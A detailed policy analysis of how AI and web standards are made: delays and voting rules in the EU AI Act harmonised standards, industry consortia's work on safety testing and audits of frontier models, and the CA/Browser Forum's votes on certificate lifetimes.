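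As part of the package, the boards asked JTC 21 to move the writing of the six most delayed drafts, which the announcement did not name, from the working group to a small group of experts already active in the committee. The working group then receives each text "for information and final comments" before the enquiry.

The boards' package also allows JTC 21 to skip the formal vote after any positive enquiry, even if countries have asked for technical changes that would normally require that vote. If it skips the vote, the committee defers their comments to the next version of the standard, which it is to start preparing immediately after publication.

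Suppose 26 of 30 countries approve a draft on robustness, and 10 of those 26 report the same fault in one of its tests. Normally the committee would correct the test and hold a formal vote on the new text. Under the package, it could publish the standard with the faulty test and correct it in the next edition. CEN-CENELEC said when work on that edition would start but not when it would finish. If the Commission cited the first edition in the meantime, companies could rely on the faulty test to show they comply with the law.

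The change could also lead more countries to vote no at the enquiry. A country that likes a draft but wants one clause corrected can usually vote yes and send a comment. If the comment will have no effect on the published text, voting no is a better way to get the correction.

ETUC reported that some experts in the working groups had concerns about the boards' decisions. It did not say what the concerns were, but said the JTC 21 chair had written an implementation plan to take them into account. An expert who has spent two years on a draft could reasonably object to becoming a commenter on someone else's text.

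CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, environmental groups and small firms. They added that the working groups would still see each draft and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. But an open enquiry gives people less influence if the committee can leave their comments for a later edition.

In November, JTC 21 received a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. According to ETUC, the Commission also promised to assess every requested standard before it goes to enquiry. This means the Commission judges quality earlier, while the committee can still change the text easily, but also that a draft can now stall before any country has voted on it.

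### EN 18286 from enquiry to citation

The working group on operational aspects agreed unanimously on the draft of EN 18286 on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began. The enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Adam Leon Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that 17 partner and liaison organisations could comment, as well as the national bodies.

CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates the approval to June. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The whole process took 1,241 days, or about three years and five months.

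| Phase | Dates | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request to agreement in the working group | 22 May 2023 to 14 October 2025 | 876 | 71% |
| Preparation of the enquiry | 14 to 30 October 2025 | 16 | 1% |
| Enquiry | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | 84 | 7% |
| End of enquiry to approval | 22 January to 11 June 2026 | 140 | 11% |
| Approval to citation | 11 June to 14 October 2026 | 125 | 10% |

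The approval date in the table comes from iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which lists the stage "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval" as completed on 11 June. This suggests that EN 18286 went through a formal vote, even though the October package would have let JTC 21 skip one after a positive enquiry.

The timing is consistent with a formal vote, which lasts eight weeks. A vote that closed on 11 June would have opened on 16 April, leaving the committee 12 weeks after the enquiry to deal with comments. If the committee had been leaving the comments for the next edition, it would hardly have needed 20 weeks after the enquiry to approve the text.

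The wording of the scope also changed. The enquiry draft covered the "improvement" of a quality management system, but the later catalogue description omits that word and adds that the standard is mainly for organisations that supply high-risk systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), which announced the publication in July, also omits "improvement". The committee therefore seems to have revised the text after the enquiry.

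The evidence suggests that there was a formal vote, but it isn't conclusive, because a catalogue may use the same label for every kind of approval. Neither of CEN-CENELEC's announcements mentions a formal vote or gives a tally, so outsiders cannot tell how many countries opposed the standard or whether the result was close. If there was a formal vote, the only requested standard known to be finished by July 2026 was completed without the main shortcut in the October package.

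### What EN 18286 checks

The standard covers how companies organise their work, though CEN-CENELEC claimed in its July announcement that it "changes everything". Going by the October 2025 draft, an assessor of a company that sells software for ranking job applicants would look at its compliance strategy, division of responsibilities and staff competence. They would also look at how the company manages data, monitors the software after sale and reports serious incidents.

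The draft has a clause on verification and validation, but the clause takes up only a page or two of a document of more than 50 pages. Because the document applies to AI systems of every kind, it cannot set a limit on how often the software may wrongly reject a qualified applicant.

The draft also does not require the company to use anyone else's test. Its list of normative references, the other standards a user must follow, is empty. An annex explains how the draft relates to the other harmonised standards, but it is informative and sets no requirements.

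As with ISO/IEC 42001, a certificate would therefore be evidence about the company rather than its software. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a company that follows EN 18286 gains a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. It gains no presumption that its software is accurate or robust.

Article 17 itself requires a quality management system, so the committee was not avoiding a harder task by writing a standard for one. Still, the standard fits awkwardly with the European Commission's checklist for judging harmonised standards, under which tests should be reproducible and requirements should concern the product rather than a company's competence or resources. This was the first AI standard that the Commission cited, and it has clauses on both competence and resources. The standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity will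 have to meet the product and testing criteria more directly.

### The other requested standards

In December 2025 the committee expected most of the other drafts to reach or finish the enquiry within months. The table compares the plans ETUC reported with each draft's status the following year. The July entries come from *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

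| Subject | Draft | Plan in December 2025 | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Finish the draft by mid-December | Enquiry draft in May; German consultation closed on 11 November |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Start the enquiry on 11 February | Missing from the July list |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Rewrite by Christmas, resolve comments by the end of January | In development in July |
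| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Start the enquiry on 23 January | Split into three parts, all in development in July |
| Technical details of logging | ISO/IEC 24970 | Close the enquiry on 10 February | In development in July |
| Quality of datasets | prEN 18284 | Working draft by early 2026 | In development in July |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Working draft by early 2026 | In development in July |
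| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Comments on a working draft until 17 December | In development in July |
| Accuracy of language systems | ISO/IEC 23282 | Comments on a committee draft until 12 December | In development in July |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Start the enquiry by February | In development in July |

The Luxembourg list uses "in development" for drafts at different stages, including those already out for enquiry. A draft still waiting for its enquiry at the end of July had little chance of publication by December. The enquiry alone takes 12 weeks, and EN 18286 took several more weeks to get from approval to publication. To be published by then, such a draft would have had to start its enquiry almost at once and skip the formal vote.

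The schedule for the risk management standard slipped even after the main arguments were over. DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of the project to 9 April 2024. CEN-CENELEC's draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to national bodies in May 2026, about five months after the committee had hoped to finish writing it.

The Finnish standards body, SFS, collected comments from 10 May to 9 July (SFS, 2026). Germany's consultation did not open until 11 September (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). DIN had published an English edition in June and later withdrew it. The September edition included a German text, so translation probably explains much of the gap. Because German comments could arrive until 11 November, JTC 21 could hardly have resolved them and held a formal vote by December.

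Even when it is finished, this standard may leave the most important decision, how much risk is acceptable, to the company it regulates. According to DIN's description, a provider must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard does not specify an acceptable level. Two suppliers of recruitment software could choose different error rates and both follow the standard. A single figure could hardly suit both recruitment software and a power grid, but letting providers set their own makes the standard more a demanding form of self-assessment than a common test.

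ETUC reported that the working group had set aside contributions for a catalogue of risks so that it could finish the main standard sooner. The group planned to return to them in a separate project in 2026. A provider that wants a list of hazards to check may have to wait for the resulting catalogue, which may well be optional.

The gap on accuracy and robustness matters most for anyone hoping to verify how an AI system behaves. In 2025, the second part of a two-part standard on trustworthiness covered them. By July 2026, the Luxembourg list included three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight, but none on accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 may still have been working on the missing part, since the list included only 17 of the committee's 35 projects in development. Narrower standards on computer vision and language systems were still in progress.

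The cybersecurity draft had got further before it ran into trouble. In autumn 2025 the working group sent it to the Commission for a preview before the enquiry. The Commission found that it needed a series of improvements to qualify as a harmonised standard, and the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. This setback is publicly documented, and it came from the Commission rather than a national vote.

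### Why the drafts were late

The voting stages took up little of the time. For EN 18286, the enquiry and an eight-week formal vote would account for 140 of the 1,241 days, or 11%. The working group took 876 days to reach agreement, although this period also includes the Commission's change of request and its review of the drafts. Countries voted during that time on whether to accept the request and open projects, but not on a finished text.

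The same JTC 21 working group drafted EN 18286 and the risk management standard, under the same voting rules and in response to the same request. It agreed unanimously on the text of EN 18286 in October 2025. In December it was still working through more than 400 "reconsideration requests" on the risk management standard, apparently requests to reopen points the group had already dealt with. The size of the committee and the early request affected both standards, so they cannot explain this difference.

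The difference in subject probably explains why the quality management standard, EN 18286, advanced faster than the risk management standard. Its drafters could build on established management standards, and its annexes compare it clause by clause with ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, and with ISO/IEC 42001. The risk management drafters had to decide how a provider should judge harm to people's health, safety and rights, which invites disagreement about values as well as technique. Two standards are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that disagreement over content caused a good part of the delay.

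If the group spent an average of 15 minutes on each request, 400 requests would take 100 hours, or about 17 days of six-hour meetings, regardless of why they were made. The requests could have come from experts correcting real mistakes or from members trying to weaken or strengthen the text, so their number does not show whether anyone was stalling.

There is also good evidence for the Commission's main explanation of the delay, a shortage of experts. In its progress report, ETUC asked for more contributions to the standard on datasets, and the committee had to restart its editorial team for conformity assessment. The boards' freeze on new projects makes sense as a way to concentrate experts on the requested texts. But the small drafting group couldn't add new people, because its members were already active in JTC 21. It could save time only by reducing the number of people who had to agree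 on each sentence.

Adam Leon Smith gives more weight to missing science and the committee's size. He argues that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no established state of the art, and describes JTC 21 as one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Missing science plausibly explains slow work on accuracy and robustness, where the drafters have to choose measurement methods. It is a less convincing explanation for slow work on logging, which mostly requires agreeing on what a system should record.

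Smith's precedents also show that good science does not guarantee quick standards. The revision of the European cement standard has taken more than a decade, although engineers have measured the strength of cement for much longer than anyone has tested language models. He also mentions delays in standards for medical devices, machinery and radio equipment. If European standards are often late in mature industries, the consensus process or the Commission's review probably contributes to the delay everywhere.

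The early request also contributed to the delay, but it is hard to say how much. It gave JTC 21 a head start on subjects that were certain to be in the Act, at the risk of having to rewrite clauses when the law changed. The Act was published in July 2024, 13 months before the missed deadline in August 2025, so the late law can explain part of the delay before publication but less of the delay after it.

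No public record shows that a negative vote delayed any of these standards. Such a vote could have happened on a later draft, since the result of the risk management enquiry is not public. Objections within the working groups are even harder to trace. The European Ombudsman has inspected documents from the standards organisations, but the public cannot see them.

The right to vote no may also have slowed the drafting before anyone used it. Experts who expect their country to reject a text have a strong bargaining position in the working group, and a convenor may keep negotiating to avoid losing the vote later. The dates do not show how much of the 876 days went on this, but they do show that removing the formal vote would have eliminated only the last part of the delay and left the long negotiation over the text.

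### How the delay changed the law

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

Proving compliance without a harmonised standard can be expensive, which gives companies a reason to want the standard finished. Smith notes that in the radio equipment case, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for outside assessments of some cybersecurity requirements until a harmonised standard became available in 2025.

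On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC reported. Under that plan, a delay in JTC 21 could have automatically postponed those duties. A company that disliked them would then have gained from each month of argument in the committee, just as the developer in the earlier example saved money while there was no test.

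Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for recruitment, credit scoring and similar uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The regulation postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

A recital in the regulation, published on EUR-Lex, lists the late standards as a reason for the postponement. Legal 500 reports that member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that enforce the Act. Politics played a part too, since the Commission presented the change as part of a package to reduce the burden of digital rules on business. The late standards may have helped people who already wanted a postponement to defend it.

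Nothing public shows that members of JTC 21 stalled to change the law, and the committee had already missed its deadline when the Commission made its proposal. But the episode may affect how members behave in future. Because the dates are fixed, further delay would leave companies facing the duties without the standards, which should encourage agreement. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension, but the EU has already moved the dates once because the standards were late, and a company that expects it to do so again has less reason to compromise.

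The postponement mainly concerns the systems for which JTC 21 is writing standards. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, its rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and most of its duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI since August 2026.

The delay will affect some of those systems well beyond 2027. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though separate rules apply to systems intended for public authorities. If companies introduced 50 new models of high-risk system a month, sixteen extra months would leave 800 more models outside the high-risk rules unless their makers significantly redesigned them.

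## Industry consortia and safety testing of frontier models

Developers who want a safety test, or want to prevent one, can work through a consortium instead of a formal standards body. A consortium's founders choose its members and voting rules, whereas ISO lets any national body join a committee. A consortium can therefore avoid some of the objections that slow a formal committee, but sometimes only by excluding those who would object.

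Four consortia do different parts of this work for AI. The Frontier Model Forum brings together companies that develop the most capable models. MLCommons runs benchmarks. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes specifications for signed records of where a picture, video or recording came from. The Agentic AI Foundation looks after shared software for AI agents, systems that can take actions such as placing an order.

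### How a charter distributes votes

The Agentic AI Foundation ties board seats to paid membership tiers. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, set it up on 9 December 2025. Eight companies joined at the top tier, Platinum: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Linux Foundation, 2025). Each has a guaranteed seat on the governing board. Platinum dues are $350,000 for a company that already belongs to the Linux Foundation.

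A new rival cannot buy such a seat because the Agentic AI Foundation has capped the tier at eight members and closed it. The rival can pay $200,000 for Gold membership and compete for a seat that Gold members share. Silver membership costs existing Linux Foundation members between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on their size. Approved universities, non-profits and government bodies can join free as Associates but cannot vote.

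The Platinum members also control which projects the foundation accepts. Nalley (2026) reports in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that the board appointed a technical committee with one representative from each Platinum member. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a project needs votes from more than half of all the committee's members (five on a committee of eight) and then the governing board's approval.

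Four Platinum members can therefore stop a project by abstaining. If four approve and four abstain, the project fails, whereas ISO would ignore the abstentions and count the result as unanimous. The applicants can try again after three months if they have made tangible progress.

A closed top tier prevents the kind of recruitment that decided the vote on plastic conduit, since 230 new members would add no votes on the technical committee. But it also makes it harder for other members to outvote the founders. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it had 305 members by October 2026, so fewer than 3% of them had a guaranteed board seat.

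FINOS, a Linux Foundation body for open-source software in finance, allows up to 15 Platinum representatives on its board of 22 (FINOS, 2024). With 15 seats, or 68%, they could form a two-thirds majority on their own. Members of the AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore consortium for AI testing, try to reach consensus. If they need a vote, only the representatives of Premier members take part, with one vote each.

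A charter can also give a veto to a whole industry. *Standards Governance Structures* describes the DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed the copy protection on DVDs. Film studios held six of the twelve board seats, and electronics manufacturers and computer companies held three each. On some matters the three industries voted separately and a proposal needed support in all three, so any one industry could block it.

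An AI consortium could give developers, their customers and independent researchers a veto each. This would let the researchers stop developers from weakening a safety test, but it would also let developers block any new test the researchers propose.

A unanimity clause gives every member a veto. Suppose each of eight companies has a 90% chance of accepting a proposed test, and they decide independently. The chance that all eight accept is 43%, while the chance that a majority of at least five accept is over 99%. Developers that face the same costs will probably not decide independently, so a majority rule may help less than these figures suggest.

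The organisation that hosts a consortium may have its own veto. The Linux Foundation's agreement for a separate fund, *The FINOS AI Supplemental Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, allows the board to amend the charter only with the foundation's approval.

The largest members have influence beyond their votes because they can leave. If one Platinum member left the Agentic AI Foundation, the foundation would lose an eighth of that tier's dues. A board that expects a founder to leave over a proposed test may drop the test without holding a vote. Leaving also frees a company from any condition of membership. A company that leaves a European committee gains much less, because customers and regulators can still expect it to meet the harmonised standard.

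### Advice, tests and conditions of membership

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its stated tasks are to identify good practice, support standards, advance research and help members and outsiders share information about risks. It focuses on severe dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Member companies have representatives on its operating board and fund its work through fees. The Forum's description of its governance doesn't include a voting rule, so it is unclear whether one company could block a recommendation.

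The Frontier Model Forum requires companies that want to join to show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and have a record of commitment to safety, according to its *Membership* page. It counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company can therefore be somewhat behind the leaders and still qualify, but a smaller developer, a university or a critic without a model cannot.

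A company must meet these conditions when it applies, but they don't set a standard that each new model must pass. The Forum's description of its work doesn't include inspecting members' models. A member can help write a recommendation on testing for biological risks and then test in some other way. The recommendation may still influence regulators or become the first draft of a formal standard, so a company has some reason to argue over its wording.

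Outsiders may have less influence on this advice than the founders planned. At its launch, the Frontier Model Forum promised to set up an advisory board within months, with members from a range of backgrounds and perspectives. In 2024 the Forum still described the board as a future plan. The Forum's description from September 2026 no longer mentions it.

MLCommons has gone further towards measuring behaviour. It announced a working group on AI safety in October 2023 and published the first full version of its benchmark, AILuminate, in December 2024. The official test sends a chatbot 12,000 prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons. MLCommons keeps these prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them. Automated evaluators judge the answers, and the chatbot receives a grade from "poor" to "excellent".

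This is close to a specified test with a threshold, which formal committees find hard to agree on. Although the sample is large in total, each category would have only about 1,000 prompts if they were spread evenly. A developer would need about three times as many for weapons alone to show a failure rate below one in 1,000.

MLCommons does not require members to earn a good grade on its benchmark, and could hardly do so, because they include universities and chip makers that sell no chatbots. A developer that dislikes the benchmark can ignore it unless a customer asks for the result. In May 2025 MLCommons helped convene 34 organisations to discuss tests for agents (MLCommons, 2025). This was a consultation, so there was no text to veto. The participants considered what evidence a manager would need before launching an agent that could take limited actions, such as issuing a refund.

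Several technology and media companies founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in February 2021, and it published its first specification in January 2022. Software that follows the specification attaches a signed record to a file. The record can show, for example, that a particular AI tool produced an image, but not that the scene in a photograph was genuine or that the AI tool was safe.

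In 2025 C2PA started a conformance programme, in which makers submit evidence about a product and the programme decides whether to add it to a public list. A company can belong to C2PA without selling a listed product. The programme therefore gives C2PA some power over products that makers want listed, but no power over its members' other conduct. Browser makers have a similar but stronger power over websites, because they can reject a certificate without anyone else's approval.

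The Agentic AI Foundation mostly works on making agents and tools compatible. One of its projects, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects AI models to tools and data. Nalley writes that MCP's maintainers are working on conformance tests, partly because attackers can trick users into granting access. These tests can show that software follows the protocol, but an agent that follows it can still place a fraudulent order.

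One of the Agentic AI Foundation's seven working groups, on accuracy and reliability, comes closer to safety testing. According to the foundation's *Working Groups* page, the group's task is to define those terms for autonomous systems, including how those systems should handle failures. All members can join, but the group can only make proposals to the governing board and technical committee.

New testing tools can also enter through a "Sandbox" phase that the board and technical committee approved for young projects (Surtani, 2026, *Catch Them Early*). A project with one maintainer, working software and a credible purpose can now qualify. It then has 12 months to apply for the next phase, which requires production use by two unaffiliated organisations and contributions from at least two. If it misses the deadline, the committee discusses archiving it.

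The deadline prevents a project from remaining undecided for years, but its effect depends on what happens by default when it passes. A tool that connects agents to databases will attract users if it works, but a safety test that no developer has to run may attract very few and could expire even if it was accurate. Its creators could still publish it elsewhere, since the committee controls only what carries the foundation's name.

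| Consortium | Work on verification | When | Must members comply? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Advice on severe risks | 2023 onwards | Companies must meet criteria to join; the advice is not among them | No inspection of models in its description |
| MLCommons | AILuminate benchmark | October 2023 to December 2024 for the first full version | No | MLCommons, using secret prompts |
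| C2PA | Signed records and a conformance programme | First specification in January 2022; programme in 2025 | Only for products that seek a listing | C2PA's programme, using makers' evidence |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Protocol conformance tests and proposals on reliability | Working groups from February 2026 | No condition in its published benefits | MCP's maintainers are developing the tests |

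### Proposals for outside checks

None of these four consortia requires frontier developers to open their models to outside auditors. A newer consortium, the Appia Foundation, is writing criteria that auditors could use. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it on 17 June with 13 members, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Appia plans to turn broad standards from ISO, IEC and others into requirements that an assessor can check.

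Appia could supply the figures that formal committees leave out. For example, if an ISO standard requires a company to test its loan software for errors but sets no limit on them, an Appia specification could name a test and perhaps a limit. A group of paying members, rather than national bodies, would then make the most contested decision, and none of the countries that approved the ISO text would vote on it.

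Developers are a minority of the Appia Foundation's 13 founders. By the foundation's own classification, four founders provide models, platforms or computing, six use AI in their products and services, two test or certify it, and one insures it. The insurer, Armilla AI, says the criteria would help underwriters price AI risk, which gives developers a commercial reason to comply. The founders include no members from government, academia or civil society, but Appia plans to give these groups an advisory board.

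Any member of Appia can join the working groups that write its specifications. The foundation's steering committee will decide whether to go on to develop complete assessment schemes, so it could block that step. Appia was still drafting the specifications in June 2026, and it warns that meeting them will not by itself prove compliance with the law.

The foundation also wants customers to reuse evidence from their suppliers. If a model provider has already shown that its model meets a criterion, a bank that builds on the model does not need to repeat the test. This could save a lot of money, but it also makes the first test more important, because a faulty result would affect every product that relies on it.

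OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* supports third-party checks and says an assessment should disclose which system the testers examined, what tools it could use, how they tried to bring out its abilities, and how they validated the results. OpenAI reports that tests with American and British government institutes led to improvements in its systems. This is useful evidence that outside testers can find real problems, although OpenAI agreed to the tests and the account is its own.

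The same page lists OpenAI's places in Appia, the Frontier Model Forum, the Agentic AI Foundation, C2PA's steering committee and SC 42. A company with this many seats can pursue a proposal in one body after losing in another. A company that wants to prevent a test can also keep trying in other bodies, but it would have to win in every one where the test's supporters might propose it. Few trade unions or consumer groups could afford to follow all five.

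The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent audits, has proposed four assurance levels for frontier developers. They range from an audit over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditors. A time-limited audit can become outdated because models and safeguards change. For example, an audit in June could correctly find that a model refuses dangerous requests, but the developer could weaken its safeguards in July.

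AVERI does not depend on a members' vote, but a developer can still block an audit by refusing access. Higher audit levels require more access to confidential information, so the developer has more to refuse. A law, customer or insurer could make refusal expensive. Without that pressure, the companies most willing to accept a demanding audit are probably those that expect to pass.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026, with work on security, identity and open protocols. Companies can comment on NIST's guidelines and supply evidence, but they have no vote, and only the agency or the government above it can stop a publication. The guidelines are voluntary, and if NIST takes them to ISO, they will need the votes of national bodies like any other draft. NIST also joined the Agentic AI Foundation as an Associate,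 so it cannot vote on what the companies there decide.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has started similar work. Biometric Update's *Entrust launches AI agent trust program as ITU develops identity frameworks* reports that a new ITU group will study both identity and trustworthiness. A signed credential can show which agent issued a refund and which company deployed it, but showing that the agent would refuse a fraudulent request requires a different test. The group's reports would not be standards, so ITU members could still object if someone later tried to turn them into standards.

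### Whether small consortia are faster

The quickest example is MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools display charts and forms inside a chatbot. The Agentic AI Foundation released it on 26 January 2026, 48 days after the foundation launched. Competitors OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, but they started from OpenAI's existing software and a community project, so much of the work was done before the launch. It was also a compatibility standard, which both companies could use to attract customers.

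The record on verification is more mixed. MLCommons took about 14 months from announcing a working group to publishing its first full benchmark, while EN 18286 took about three years and five months from the Commission's request to citation. This comparison overstates MLCommons's speed advantage, because EN 18286 gives companies a legal benefit and the benchmark does not, so developers can ignore the benchmark and have less reason to fight over it.

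C2PA published a specification within a year of its founding, but its conformance programme followed more than three years later. Its founders may have needed time to build products before anyone could check them. Even so, the time to the first specification leaves out most of the time it took to introduce checking.

Office Open XML shows how a quick agreement can postpone objections. Ecma took about a year to turn Microsoft's format into a standard, which then failed its first vote at ISO and IEC. Ecma was faster partly because many of the objectors had not taken part in its process.

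Small groups can be slow too. *Standards Governance Structures* describes how, in the early 2000s, two rival technology companies spent more than a year negotiating a contract before they could work together on specifications. The contract ran to more than 30 pages because each company feared that the other would gain an advantage. Ready-made charters now let a new project start within days, but they do not remove the distrust between rivals. The same chapter warns that a dominant company may join a rival effort to delay it with repeated amendments and procedural objections.

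Adopting a safety test quickly is only useful if the test covers enough of the risky products. Suppose ten developers cause equal amounts of harm. Six form a consortium and adopt a test after six months, while a formal body takes 30 months but gets all ten to adopt it. Over five years, the consortium's test covers 60% of the harm for 54 months, equivalent to 32.4 months of full coverage. The formal body's test provides 30 months of full coverage, slightly less than the consortium's.

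If the four developers outside the consortium cause 60% of the harm, the consortium provides only 21.6 months of full coverage, less than the formal body provides. This concern is realistic because a developer that expects to fail a test has good reason not to join. If all ten developers caused equal harm, using both routes would give 44.4 months, provided the consortium's test did not delay the formal one. The consortium's test might speed up the formal committee's work by giving it a tested draft. But *Standards Governance Structures* notes that whoever writes the first draft has an outsized influence on the result, so the six founders would also shape the test for the other four.

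There is no known documented case of a member vetoing a verification proposal at the Frontier Model Forum, MLCommons, C2PA or the Agentic AI Foundation. This is only weak evidence that members have not blocked any, since a founder can discourage a proposal before anyone writes it down. Members also have less reason to veto a proposal that is only advice, because a company can agree to a recommendation and then not follow it.

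A future veto at the Agentic AI Foundation would be easier to trace than one in JTC 21. The foundation's technical committee records its meetings, lets anyone watch them, and publishes reasons when it declines a project. If the committee rejects a safety test, researchers could see which companies did not support the test and compare their reasons with the cost of taking it.

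## How issuers and browsers vote on web security certificates

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser checks the site's certificate to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. A certificate is a small signed file that links the site's domain name to a cryptographic key. Companies called certificate authorities, or issuers, sign these files after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each decide which issuers to trust, and their browsers warn users away from a site whose certificate comes from any other issuer.

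Issuers and browser makers write the rules for certificates in a consortium, the CA/Browser Forum. The rules cover, for example, how an issuer must check who controls a domain and how long a certificate may last. The forum has no regulatory power, according to its *Bylaws*, but browser makers require issuers to follow its rules as a condition of trust.

Members vote by email on a public list, so outsiders can see how each company voted. They have also voted repeatedly on much the same proposal, which makes the forum a better place to study blocking than the confidential European AI committee.

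### A threshold for each group

To pass, a ballot needs yes votes from at least two-thirds of the issuers and "fifty percent (50%) plus one (1)" of the browser makers, not counting abstentions. At least one member of each group must vote yes. Abstentions do count towards the quorum, which is more than half of the members that usually attend.

Each group can therefore block the other. If 30 issuers vote, 11 can defeat a proposal that every browser maker supports. If four browser makers vote, two can defeat a proposal that every issuer supports. Fewer votes can be enough when few members take part. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026) lists Apple and Mozilla as the only browser makers that voted, so either could have defeated a text that all 19 voting issuers approved.

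Each organisation has one vote and its affiliates have none, so a large issuer cannot gain votes through subsidiaries. Website owners and visitors have no vote, though issuers and browsers both claim to speak for them.

The procedure can take as little as 44 days. A member with two endorsers can propose a ballot, and members then get at least seven days to discuss it, seven days to vote and 30 days to raise patent claims. The patent stage is another veto point, because the vote is automatically void if a member declares that it is excluding a patent from the forum's licensing terms. The proposers must hold another vote after a patent group has examined the problem.

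### The dispute over certificate lifetimes

A certificate records a check that an issuer made, and the facts can change afterward. A company that sells its domain name may still hold a valid certificate, which it could use to impersonate the new owner. Issuers can revoke certificates, but browsers do not always detect this in time, so an early expiry date is more dependable.

| Date of vote | Proposed maximum lifetime | Issuers: yes, no, abstain | Browser makers: yes, no, abstain | Result |
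|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 398 days | 1, 24, 3 | 2, 2, 1 | Failed in both groups |
| March 2017 | 825 days | 24, 0, 3 | 5, 0, 1 | Passed |
| September 2019 | 398 days | 11, 20, 2 | 7, 0, 0 | Failed among issuers |
| July 2020 | 398 days, with other browser requirements | 15, 4, 1 | 5, 0, 1 | Passed |
| April 2025 | 47 days, in stages to 2029 | 25, 0, 5 | 4, 0, 0 | Passed |

At the start of 2017, most certificates could last up to 39 months. Google proposed a limit of 398 days, about 13 months, to take effect six months after the vote. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017) records that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, was the only issuer in favour.

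In separate statements titled *Ballot 185 (Revised)*, several opponents objected mainly to the speed of the change. Microsoft agreed with shortening certificate lifetimes but said this limit was too short to be workable (Cloutier, 2017). Cisco wanted one-year certificates on a longer timetable (Purvis, 2017). The issuer Comodo argued that many customers lacked the staff, expertise or automation to cope (Alden, 2017). Symantec asked for notice before companies set their annual budgets and said it could accept 27 months (Symantec, 2017).

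The following month, members approved a limit of 825 days, or about 27 months. No issuer voted against it, according to the security researcher Scott Helme. The failed vote had therefore led quickly to a compromise, though not to the limit Google wanted.

Google proposed shorter limits again in 2019. At the time, an issuer could rely on one check of a domain for 825 days and, on the last day, issue a certificate valid for another 825, so a mistake could last four and a half years. The new limits would have cut this to a little over two years, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019). All seven browser makers voted yes, including Microsoft and Qihoo 360, which had opposed the same limit in 2017. But only 11 of the 31 issuers that voted yes or no were in favour, and the proposal needed 21.

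According to Helme, the most common objection was that website operators were not ready and would struggle to renew certificates by hand. Some issuers had polled their customers, but Helme thought the questions were loaded or vague. He also suspected that some issuers were not ready themselves, because he knew of only about five that supported the standard method of automatic renewal.

Even without the double threshold, the proposal would have lost. If all votes had been counted together and a simple majority were enough, it would have failed 20 to 18, because issuers greatly outnumbered browser makers.

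### Apple acts alone

Five months after the second failure, Apple told the forum's February 2020 meeting that it would impose the limit itself. Its devices would not trust certificates issued on or after 1 September if they were valid for more than 398 days. Entrust (2020), an issuer that had voted against the limit, warned that Apple might also withdraw trust from the issuer's root certificate, on which all its other certificates depend.

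Apple's Clint Wilson gave written notice of the 398-day limit on certificate lifespans in *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (2020), posted to a public Mozilla mailing list in March. Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla replied that she would have preferred a decision by the forum, but that "the ball is already rolling". In July, Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020) announced that Mozilla intended to adopt the limit even if a new ballot failed. Mozilla had surveyed every issuer it trusted, and all of them planned to comply by September.

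The ballot passed a week later. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020) shows that, of the 20 issuers that had voted no in 2019, seven now voted yes, four voted no again, one abstained and eight did not vote.

These votes do not show that seven companies changed their minds about the limit. The ballot combined the limit with other requirements from browser makers, and the Greek issuer HARICA still called the limit controversial when voting yes (*VOTING BEGINS*, 2020). By then a no vote could not have preserved two-year certificates, because Apple would have rejected them anyway.

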